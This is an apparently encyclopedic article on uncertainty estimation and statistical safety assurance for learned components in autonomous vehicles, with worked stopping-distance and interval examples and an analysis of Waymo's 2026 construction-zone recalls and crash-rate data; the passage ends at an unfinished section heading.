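# Uncertainty-aware machine learning for safety-critical autonomous systems

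## Learned components in autonomous systems and the limits of what they know

Uncertainty-aware machine learning is a branch of engineering and statistics that deals with learned systems whose outputs include a measure of how wrong they may be. Its most demanding use is in autonomous systems, such as cars, drones, aircraft, underwater vehicles and robots, which act on the physical world with little moment-to-moment human control. Many of these machines depend on learned components, parts whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. The usual learned component is a neural network, a large mathematical function containing numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. These networks find pedestrians in camera images, predict where other cars will go and, in some designs, steer.

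Engineers can check a hand-written program against a specification, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. Engineers can therefore specify a learned component's behaviour only in part and cannot assure it in all cases, as Kläs (2018) observes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*. An ordinary network also returns an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. As a result, researchers need to attach an accurate statement of possible error to each output and prove what the whole system will do within that error.

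### The control loop

An autonomous system works in a loop. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) take readings. An estimator uses these readings to estimate where the vehicle is, what is around it and how fast each object is moving. A planner then chooses a manoeuvre, and actuators such as brakes or propellers carry it out. This changes the situation, so the sensors take new readings and the loop repeats, usually many times a second.

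An error in one part of the control loop spreads to the rest. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, gives the example of a small drone meant to hover at 10 metres. Its barometer readings fluctuate, a gust pushes it up or down, and the controller corrects the throttle using an imperfect model of thrust. With poor filtering or badly tuned corrections, the drone keeps oscillating around the target height.

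Learned components are used mostly for estimation, where the sensor readings are too complex for hand-written rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable without satellite positioning. A neural network divides its sonar images into regions, and more conventional software handles faults, the battery and the mission plan.

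A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, as when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Car makers follow the ISO 26262 standard, under which engineers identify the hazards of the whole vehicle, derive safety goals from them, and grade each goal from A (lowest) to D (highest). Only then do they set requirements for an individual network. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, conclude that no technique can make a neural network safe by itself, because safety is a property of the whole car. For example, a network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may be acceptable in a car that also has a good radar, but not in one that relies on the network alone.

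### A car, a pedestrian and 23.6 metres

One example will serve throughout. A car travels at 15 m/s, which is 54 km/h. When its software decides to brake, 0.5 seconds pass before the brakes bite, and the car then slows at 7 m/s². With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 7) = 7.5 + 16.1 ≈ 23.6 metres.

Suppose a camera network reports that the nearest pedestrian is 30 metres away, and the car has 6.4 metres to spare. The dangerous error is an overestimate of more than 6.4 metres, while an underestimate of the same size causes only a needless stop. Aravantinos and Schlicht insist on defining faults this way. A safety engineer treats a fault as either present or absent, and uses a continuous measure of uncertainty to decide which.

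The likelihood of that fault depends on the probability distribution of the errors, which describes how probable each size of error is. The standard deviation measures the spread of a distribution, as the typical distance of a value from the average. If the errors average zero and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the network overestimates by more than 6.4 metres about once in 1,500 cases. With a standard deviation of 5 metres, it does so about once in ten. The network outputs 30 metres in both cases, so the output alone does not show how likely the fault is.

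The prior is the probability distribution held before new evidence arrives, and the posterior is the distribution after updating on that evidence. If 100 of every 1,000 upright shapes at the roadside are pedestrians, and a detector fires on 90% of pedestrians and 5% of other shapes, it will fire on 90 pedestrians and 45 other shapes. The prior probability that a shape is a pedestrian is 10%, and the posterior probability after the detector fires is 90/135, or two thirds.

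Two events are independent when knowing that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. If a network misses a pedestrian in one image out of 100, and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the same person in two consecutive images is one in 10,000. But consecutive images share the same fog, lens and dark coat, so one miss makes another more likely. The true probability may be closer to one in 100, in which case multiplying would underestimate it a hundredfold.

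### Data, model and environment

A learned component can fall short because of its data, its model or the environment where it works. There may be too little data, or the data may be too noisy or unrepresentative. For example, the training images may include hardly any children at night, or the recorded distances may be off by a metre.

A model can have the wrong form even when data is plentiful. For example, a network may in effect have learned to judge distance from apparent height alone. Through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall at 30 metres fills about 57 pixels, as does a child 1.2 metres tall at 21 metres. The network would estimate 30 metres for both, even though the child is inside the stopping distance. Correcting this error requires another cue, such as the point where the feet meet the road, because more pictures of adults would not help.

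The environmental limit concerns conditions that the designers did not provide for. Engineers and regulators use the term "operational design domain" for the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which a system is designed. *Advice Letter 0004*, which Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo filed with a California regulator, cites an enlarged domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025, covering additional parts of Northern and Southern California.

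Distribution shift is a related statistical concept. It occurs when a system operates in conditions that differ from those in which engineers gathered its training data. This can happen even inside the design domain. For example, if the domain includes night driving but almost all the training images come from daytime, the car encounters a shift every evening.

Kläs divides uncertainty differently, using a scheme he developed with Vollmer. Model fit is the error that remains when a model works on good inputs from its intended setting. Data quality is the additional uncertainty from poor inputs during use, such as a dark or unfocused image. Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is currently operating in the setting for which it was built and tested; a recogniser tested on German traffic signs is out of scope on American roads. The two divisions only partly overlap, mainly because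 "data" refers to the live input in Kläs's scheme and to the training examples in the other.

| Shortcoming in the example | Of the three limits | In the scheme of Kläs |
|---|---|---|
| Few training images of children at night | Data | Model fit, or scope compliance if the test images have the same gap |
| Distance judged from apparent height alone | Model | Model fit |
| Smeared lens on a familiar road | Data, loosely | Data quality |
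| Fog that the designers left out | Environment | Scope compliance |

Kläs' separate category for live inputs is useful in practice. Knowing that an image has low resolution does not help a network recognise the object in it, so training tends to discard that information, even though it is needed to predict the network's error. Among other remedies, he suggests a second model used only to estimate the first model's uncertainty.

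### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers more often divide uncertainty by its nature than by its location. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world or the sensor, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned, and more or better data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the standard introduction, links the growing interest in this distinction to practical applications and their safety requirements. An engineer can use the distinction to decide whether to collect more data, which addresses epistemic uncertainty, or to use a better sensor or a longer following distance, which address aleatoric uncertainty.

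A common formal version imagines many candidate networks, each with different weights w that fit the training data about equally well. For an image x and a distance y, the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits into two terms:

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, w)] + Var(E[y | x, w]).

The first term is the average noise variance predicted by the candidates and represents the aleatoric part. The second is the variance of their mean predictions and represents the epistemic part. If three equally plausible networks predict 28, 30 and 32 metres, each with a noise variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.7. The total variance is 3.7, so the standard deviation is about 1.9 metres.

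Some uncertainty is hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. When a distant, blurred figure is only a few pixels high, the uncertainty looks aleatoric for that camera, since a million more images of the same quality would leave the pixels just as ambiguous. Yet a better lens would remove much of it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that more examples of the same sort cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring an additional feature can. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), when a second feature separates two overlapping classes, aleatoric uncertainty falls but epistemic uncertainty rises, because the examples are now scattered through a larger space with more empty regions. A car fitted with an additional sensor such as lidar therefore also needs more training data.

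Uncertainty about a person in a mascot costume is mostly epistemic, because the network would learn to recognise people in costume if it were trained on images of them. Some uncertainty may remain even after that training. If a costumed person standing still looks exactly like a shop's plastic figure, knowing exactly how often each occurs would still give only a probability between 0 and 1 that the object is a person.

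Fog that never appeared in the training images creates both kinds of uncertainty. It scatters light and removes detail, which is aleatoric, and the network has never learned how distance looks through it, which is epistemic. Khan and colleagues likewise classify the variability of weather as aleatoric and inadequate modelling or testing of it as epistemic. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by Gansch and Adee of the car supplier Bosch, adds a third kind, ontological uncertainty, for relevant things that are missing from the model altogether. This would include fog if the designers never thought of it. In the paper's example, an astronomer models a universe with two planets. Better measurement of the orbits reduces epistemic uncertainty, but a third planet that nobody suspected would make the whole model wrong, and no quantity in the model measures that possibility.

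The network's own confidence score often does not fall in such cases. A network that sorts images into classes usually computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into percentages by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 94%, 5% and 2% (rounded), whether or not the image resembles the training set. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that training also pushes the network towards overconfident outputs, because the training labels put all the probability on one class. Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, illustrates a lack of uncertainty-awareness with two test photographs, which an image network labelled "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and "stone wall" with 88%.

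### The dispute over the division

Several recent papers argue that the division is less sound than its popularity suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, find that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that can be reduced. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the same two terms for different things because they have many more than two concepts to define. It proposes starting from the decision at stake and the loss attached to each mistake. For the car, that would mean comparing the loss from a collision with the loss from a needless stop.

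The published version of that paper, by Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), shows that popular measures from information theory can be poor estimators of what people take them to measure, though they remain useful for choosing which data to collect next. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, cites two studies from 2024 that cast doubt on whether anyone can cleanly separate uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to noise in large networks, where the two interact.

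The most consequential criticism for safety comes from *Position* (2026), which argues for a third source, domain uncertainty, alongside the other two. A predictive distribution p(y | x) describes the answer y for a given input x, but not how unusual x is. *Position* therefore calls for the joint distribution p(x, y), which equals p(y | x) multiplied by p(x), the probability of meeting such an input. In unfamiliar fog, the three candidate networks above might all output 40 metres, because they share the same training images and the same blind spot. The epistemic term would then be zero when it should be large. A low p(x) could still show that the input is unfamiliar, provided that engineers can estimate the probability of something as complicated as a camera image, which is itself difficult.

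The division has been defended against this criticism, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls it "Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning". A more modest defence concedes that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. The result seems to be pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, and the uncertainty would then be epistemic. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) also keeps both terms and makes the classification depend on the task and the modelling assumptions. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) compares the problem to the old disagreement between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians, since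 what counts as reducible depends on what counts as knowledge.

The relative reading seems right for engineering. Once the sensors, type of model and task are fixed, the question of whether more data of the same kind would help has an answer, and knowing it is worth money. Numerical estimates of the two parts of the uncertainty deserve much less trust, especially outside the design domain, where agreement among the candidate models is no evidence that they are right.

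### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's difficulties with road construction in 2026 are an example of an environmental limit met in service. Its driverless cars carried passengers on freeways in five areas of the United States. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software, resumed service on 25 June and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

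On 5 November three more Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported on 17 November in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Two further recalls followed that week. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy for closed lanes and said the closed-lane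 events had caused no collisions or injuries.

A design domain written as a list of roads cannot capture temporary changes to those roads. The freeway was on the list, but on certain nights cones and signs turned part of it into a construction zone, which the car had to recognise for itself. The recall report gives two causes for cars entering these zones. Some software failed to recognise the zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The report attributes the six Phoenix entries to the first cause, but does not specify whether one or both causes led to the seven in the Bay Area. Better uncertainty estimates could help a car recognise a construction zone, but they would not correct a planner that had the right information and gave too much priority to other hazards.

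### The argument for awareness of limits

Why should a system carry a measure of its own possible error, instead of simply being made more accurate? The argument has three premises.

First, errors cluster. Waymo's recall report describes 13 entries into construction zones, all on three days. Errors are far from independent across a fleet because every car runs much the same software. If one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but a fleet could achieve that average and still fail repeatedly in one uncommon setting. Clustering can also be useful, because a system that recognises the conditions in which errors gather can treat them as a warning.

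The second premise is that testing at design time cannot find all of those conditions. Test data come from the past, and the world changes. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that a slight shift in a pedestrian's position within an image can change a network's output, so its failures look as random as those of worn hardware even though the program is fixed. Some situations are also hard to anticipate. One of the November recalls followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Gansch and Adee recommend first preventing uncertainty, for example by narrowing the design domain, and then removing known weaknesses, but they judge that these two steps cannot reduce uncertainty enough in an open environment.

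The third premise is that a system with a warning can act more safely. In the running example, a car that slows from 15 to 10 m/s needs about 12 metres to stop instead of 23.6. Waymo's June software slowed a car whenever the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. But the reaction has to suit the danger. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that on 20 April an empty Waymo car detected that a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that the water was impassable. The car lacked a fallback that would have brought it to a stop after the warning.

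Awareness of limits therefore improves safety if the warning catches a large enough share of the faults and the response fits them. ISO 26262 calls that share diagnostic coverage, and Aravantinos and Schlicht consider measuring it one of the open tasks for uncertainty estimation. Gansch and Adee doubt that tolerance built into a system can do much about ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. They rely more on observing the cars in use and correcting them.

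A fixed safety margin is simpler than one that follows conditions and contains no estimator that can fail, but a margin large enough for fog is needlessly large in clear air. Suppose, for illustration, that distance errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre in clear air and 6 metres in fog, and that fog makes up 2% of driving. The overall variance is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 36 = 1.7, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 metres and a three-standard-deviation margin of 3.9 metres. An overestimate of distance exceeds this margin about once in 20,000 cases in clear air, but about once in four in fog. Setting the margin for fog instead would make it 18 metres. A car that first detects a pedestrian at a reported 30 metres would then have 12 metres in which to stop, which would limit it to about 10 m/s on such a road even in clear air. With a margin that follows conditions, it could drive at 15 m/s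 in clear air and slow to 10 m/s only in fog.

A variable safety margin is only as good as the uncertainty estimate behind it. A car that mistakes fog for clear air will choose a small margin when its error is large. Setting a fixed minimum beneath the variable margin is a simple safeguard, and it may be enough within a narrow design domain, such as a shuttle on a private road at walking pace. On open roads it does not cover the worst failures, because extra metres of stopping distance do not protect a pedestrian whom the network has not detected.

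## Confidence, credible and prediction intervals, and how much testing they require

An interval shows how wrong an estimate may be. The three common kinds look alike because each is a pair of numbers with a percentage. Confidence and credible intervals both describe a fixed unknown quantity, such as a network's average error, but the percentage means something different in each. A prediction interval describes the next single observation, such as the network's error on the camera's next image.

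### One set of errors, three intervals

Suppose engineers test the camera network on 25 images for which lidar gives the true distance to the pedestrian. Each error is the network's distance minus the lidar's, so a positive error is an overestimate, which is the dangerous kind. The errors average 0.4 metres. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of exactly 2 metres.

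An average of 25 such errors has a standard deviation of 2/√25 = 0.4 metres. In a normal distribution 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the 95% confidence interval for the network's long-run average error is

0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.4, or −0.4 to 1.2 metres.

The 95% means that if engineers repeated the test many times, each time with 25 new images, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average error. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true average error, though people often read it that way. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, explains that the ends of the interval are random only until the data are collected, after which the interval either contains the true value or does not.

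A credible interval gives the probability that people usually want, but it requires a prior. Suppose experience with earlier versions of the network suggests an average error near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Bayes' rule weights each source by one over its variance, which is 1/0.25 = 4 for the prior and 1/0.16 = 6.25 for the test. The posterior mean is then 0.4 × 6.25/10.25 ≈ 0.24 metres, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√10.25 ≈ 0.31 metres. The 95% credible interval runs from −0.4 to 0.9 metres, so given the prior and the model, the average error lies in that range with 95% probability. With a flat prior, the credible interval would have the same endpoints as the confidence interval, which helps explain why people confuse the two.

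The next single error varies around the average, so a prediction interval must allow for both the scatter of individual errors and the doubt about their average. The variances add to 4 + 0.16 = 4.16, whose square root is 2.04, and the 95% prediction interval is

0.4 ± 1.96 × 2.04, or −3.6 to 4.4 metres.

A braking car needs the prediction interval because its safety depends on the error for the pedestrian ahead, not the average error. With 2,500 test images, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.08 metres either side of the average, while the prediction interval would still extend 3.9 metres. If an engineer used the confidence interval to set 1.2 metres as the largest likely overestimate, the network would exceed it in about one image in three. The prediction interval's weak point is its assumption that errors follow a bell-shaped distribution. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption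 by taking its bound from ranked past errors.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. Suppose the car reports its distance estimate plus or minus 4 metres, and engineers check 1,000 such intervals.

| Conditions | Images | Intervals containing the true distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 900 | 882 | 98% |
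| Rain | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Night | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

This network's intervals have 95% coverage averaged over the test conditions, but at night they miss the pedestrian's true position more than one time in three. The average depends on the mix of conditions in the test. If a car did half its driving in dry daylight and half at night, the same network would have coverage of only 81.5%.

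Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector is calibrated, 80% of the shapes it rates 80% likely to be pedestrians are pedestrians. The usual summary score, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bins by stated probability and averages the bins' gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. But gaps of opposite sign can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a detector gives an 80% rating to 300 shapes by day, of which 270 are pedestrians, and to 100 shapes at night, of which 50 are. The score is zero because exactly 80% of the shapes (320 of 400) are pedestrians, even though the detector is too cautious by day and badly overconfident at night.

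A detector can be perfectly calibrated in every condition and still not be useful. In the earlier example, 100 of every 1,000 upright shapes at the roadside were pedestrians, so a detector that gave every shape a 10% probability of being a pedestrian would be perfectly calibrated there but could not tell a person from a post. It lacks sharpness, which means probabilities close to 0 or 1 for a detector and narrowness for an interval. Sharpness is useful only alongside calibration, because a network can always produce narrow intervals that are wrong.

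Checking coverage and calibration separately in each condition that matters avoids misleading averages. But each division of the data leaves fewer cases per condition, and the conditions of most concern, such as children at night in rain, have the fewest.

### Trials without a failure

Safety testing is an extreme case of this shortage, because the event of interest may never occur during the test. Suppose a car completes n independent trials, such as staged encounters with a dummy pedestrian, without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, it had a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of doing so. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

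(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean trials, the exact limit is 0.99% and the rule gives 1%. A system that hits no pedestrians in 300 encounters could therefore still have a long-run rate of about one hit per hundred encounters.

Once failures occur, engineers can use the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. For k failures in n trials, its lower end is the failure probability at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the probability at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. One failure in 300 trials gives an interval from 0.008% to 1.84%. Whatever the true probability is, the interval covers it at least 95% of the time, and often more because failures come in whole numbers. With one failure, the car would need 473 trials instead of 299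 to support the claim that its failure probability is at most 1%, with one-sided 95% confidence.

The same method applies to the night images in the table. With 26 successes out of 40, the interval for the network's true night-time coverage runs from about 48% to 79%. This rules out 95% but is far too wide to estimate the coverage precisely. Verification methods also place such intervals on the probabilities of a system moving from one state to another.

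All of this assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Three hundred encounters with one dummy on one dry afternoon provide little information about performance in rain, and n in the formula should then be much smaller than 300. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the independence assumption with a model in which a failure may change the probability that the next run fails.

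### How far the prior drives the result

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for the failure probability. A Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b, is convenient because it is easy to update. After k failures in n trials, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior, so a acts like a count of earlier failures and b like a count of earlier successes. The result depends on the prior, and four different priors give four different results for the same 300 failure-free trials.

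| Prior | Meaning | 95% upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | All failure probabilities equally likely | 0.99% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | A standard default with more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.64% |
| Beta(1, 999) | Roughly 1,000 earlier trials without failure | 0.23% |
| Beta(2, 98) | An expected failure probability of 2% | 1.2% |

The largest limit is about five times the smallest, only because the engineer's beliefs beforehand were different. Even the limits from the two default priors, which people often choose because they seem to assume nothing, differ by half. With more failures, the limits would be closer together. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compared how many miles a car must drive to support a given claim about fatal events. After one such event, the uniform prior required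 21% more miles than the Jeffreys prior, and after 43 events only 1% more. The prior therefore matters most for safe systems, because they have few failures.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free calculation to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, a fleet that wants to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher must drive

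n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

The failure-free test requires the fewest miles of the tests Kalra and Paddock considered. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is better, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the failure-free test requires only 3.9 million miles and showing a 20% improvement requires 161 million. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety through test driving alone and need other methods.

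Their assumed fleet of a hundred cars was larger than any company had at the time, but Waymo's fleet now runs into the thousands. Their 20% improvement was only an illustration, and larger differences are much easier to detect. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles, some 580 million miles of driving would give about an 87% chance of showing with 95% confidence that its rate is below the benchmark. This comes from an exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

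### A billion flight hours

The customary target for an aircraft system is much stricter, at about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 34 years of continuous flying by ten thousand aircraft.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA's Langley Research Center, long before driverless cars reached the roads, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few to support a sound conclusion.

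They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement engineers see as they find and repair faults. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six faults. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over from the car, and recommended the models as an aid to planning tests.

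The other way to get around the testing requirement is redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system votes on their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if the true rate is once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not show it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Two networks in a car are even less likely to fail independently if they were trained on the same images.

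Butler and Finelli, writing about conventional code, argued that software may be good enough for aviation even if no one can show it by testing. In their view, the options are to accept a lower requirement or to give up proving the higher one by experiment. One exception is a function that acts rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system takes one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The exception does not cover flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second, or a car's camera network.

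### What Waymo's record shows

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. This is the 82% reduction the company advertises. The reduction was 95% for crashes with a serious injury or a death.

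The rates imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Waymo computes its 95% confidence intervals with an exact Poisson method for the rates and a Clopper-Pearson method for the percentages. If the benchmark is treated as exact, applying the Poisson method to 183 crashes gives a rate between 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles, or a reduction of 79% to 85%. Serious crashes number only about 3 against an expected 58, so the interval for their reduction is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%, but chance cannot plausibly explain either reduction.

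Those intervals cover only random variation in crash counts, but the comparison also depends on how Waymo built the human benchmark. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo says it cannot easily put a confidence interval on the correction, so the published intervals omit this uncertainty.

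The overall figure is also an average. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and 65% in Los Angeles, where the benchmark is 2.49. No one can compute the figure for night driving, because Waymo's source for human mileage gives only annual totals.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar result in *Rise of the machines*, an outside study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, but handled under-reporting differently. They read the narratives of 977 incidents involving highly automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over Waymo's 50 million driverless miles in that period, they counted 64 such crashes, a rate 0.32 times the human one (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to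 0.32).

Injuries fell partly because the Waymo had no occupants in nearly half of the 64 crashes. Waymo replies that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, a measure that does not depend on whether its own car was occupied, also fell by 82%. There is little evidence for small categories. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's larger and later data, injury crashes with cyclists are down 86%.

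The evidence on injuries is therefore strong for this company's cars on city streets, but they have driven too few miles to say the same about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would fall just short of the 275 million needed for 95% confidence, and one death would leave an upper limit of 1.75 per 100 million. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for city streets. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers in the same places would be expected to have only 1.1, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

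Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but this inference assumes that the rare crashes that kill resemble the more common ones that injure. Software might avoid ordinary collisions very well and still have a rare fault of its own at high speed, and the comparison excludes freeways.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a car before it reaches the road, from simulation, design reviews and checks of its simpler safety systems. They could express that knowledge as a prior, but specifying a full Beta distribution means assuming far more than they know. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the features of the prior that evidence supports, then use the most pessimistic prior with those features.

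In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the engineer states a probability θ that the car meets a design goal ε, say one fatal event per 9.2 billion miles, which is 100 times better than human drivers. Infinitely many priors fit that single statement. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the desired claim, that the rate is at most p. For a record without deaths, the worst prior has just two points. It places probability θ exactly at ε, the least impressive rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ only just above p, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean miles, 95% confidence requires

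n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε),

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With p at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and θ = 0.9, the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ = 0.1 it is 476 million. Even odds give 273 million, almost the same as RAND.

The reduction in test miles comes entirely from the prior. At θ = 0.95 the formula requires no driving, because the engineer already has the confidence that the test was meant to supply. So 69 million miles are enough only if someone can justify, before road testing, 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple back-up system without learned components, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, might justify that confidence, because engineers can verify such systems by established methods. This is plausible for some faults, but a back-up system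 does not help when both it and the main system fail to detect a pedestrian.

The method is also demanding after a failure. To support a stricter claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles even with θ = 0.9, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than ε, because the engineer gave no reason to believe one.

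An assessment meant to be cautious can still be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one quantity, such as confidence in a limit, can give an over-optimistic answer when reused for another, such as the expected failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a similar problem with data. They consider a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, and many logs record that it failed but not which way. Even when an assessor tries to use such logs cautiously, the conclusion can be dangerously optimistic. In the running example, the log would not show whether the car stopped needlessly or collided.

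Better logs are hard to obtain. When a monitor triggers the brakes and no accident follows, nobody can observe whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it.

### When the software changes

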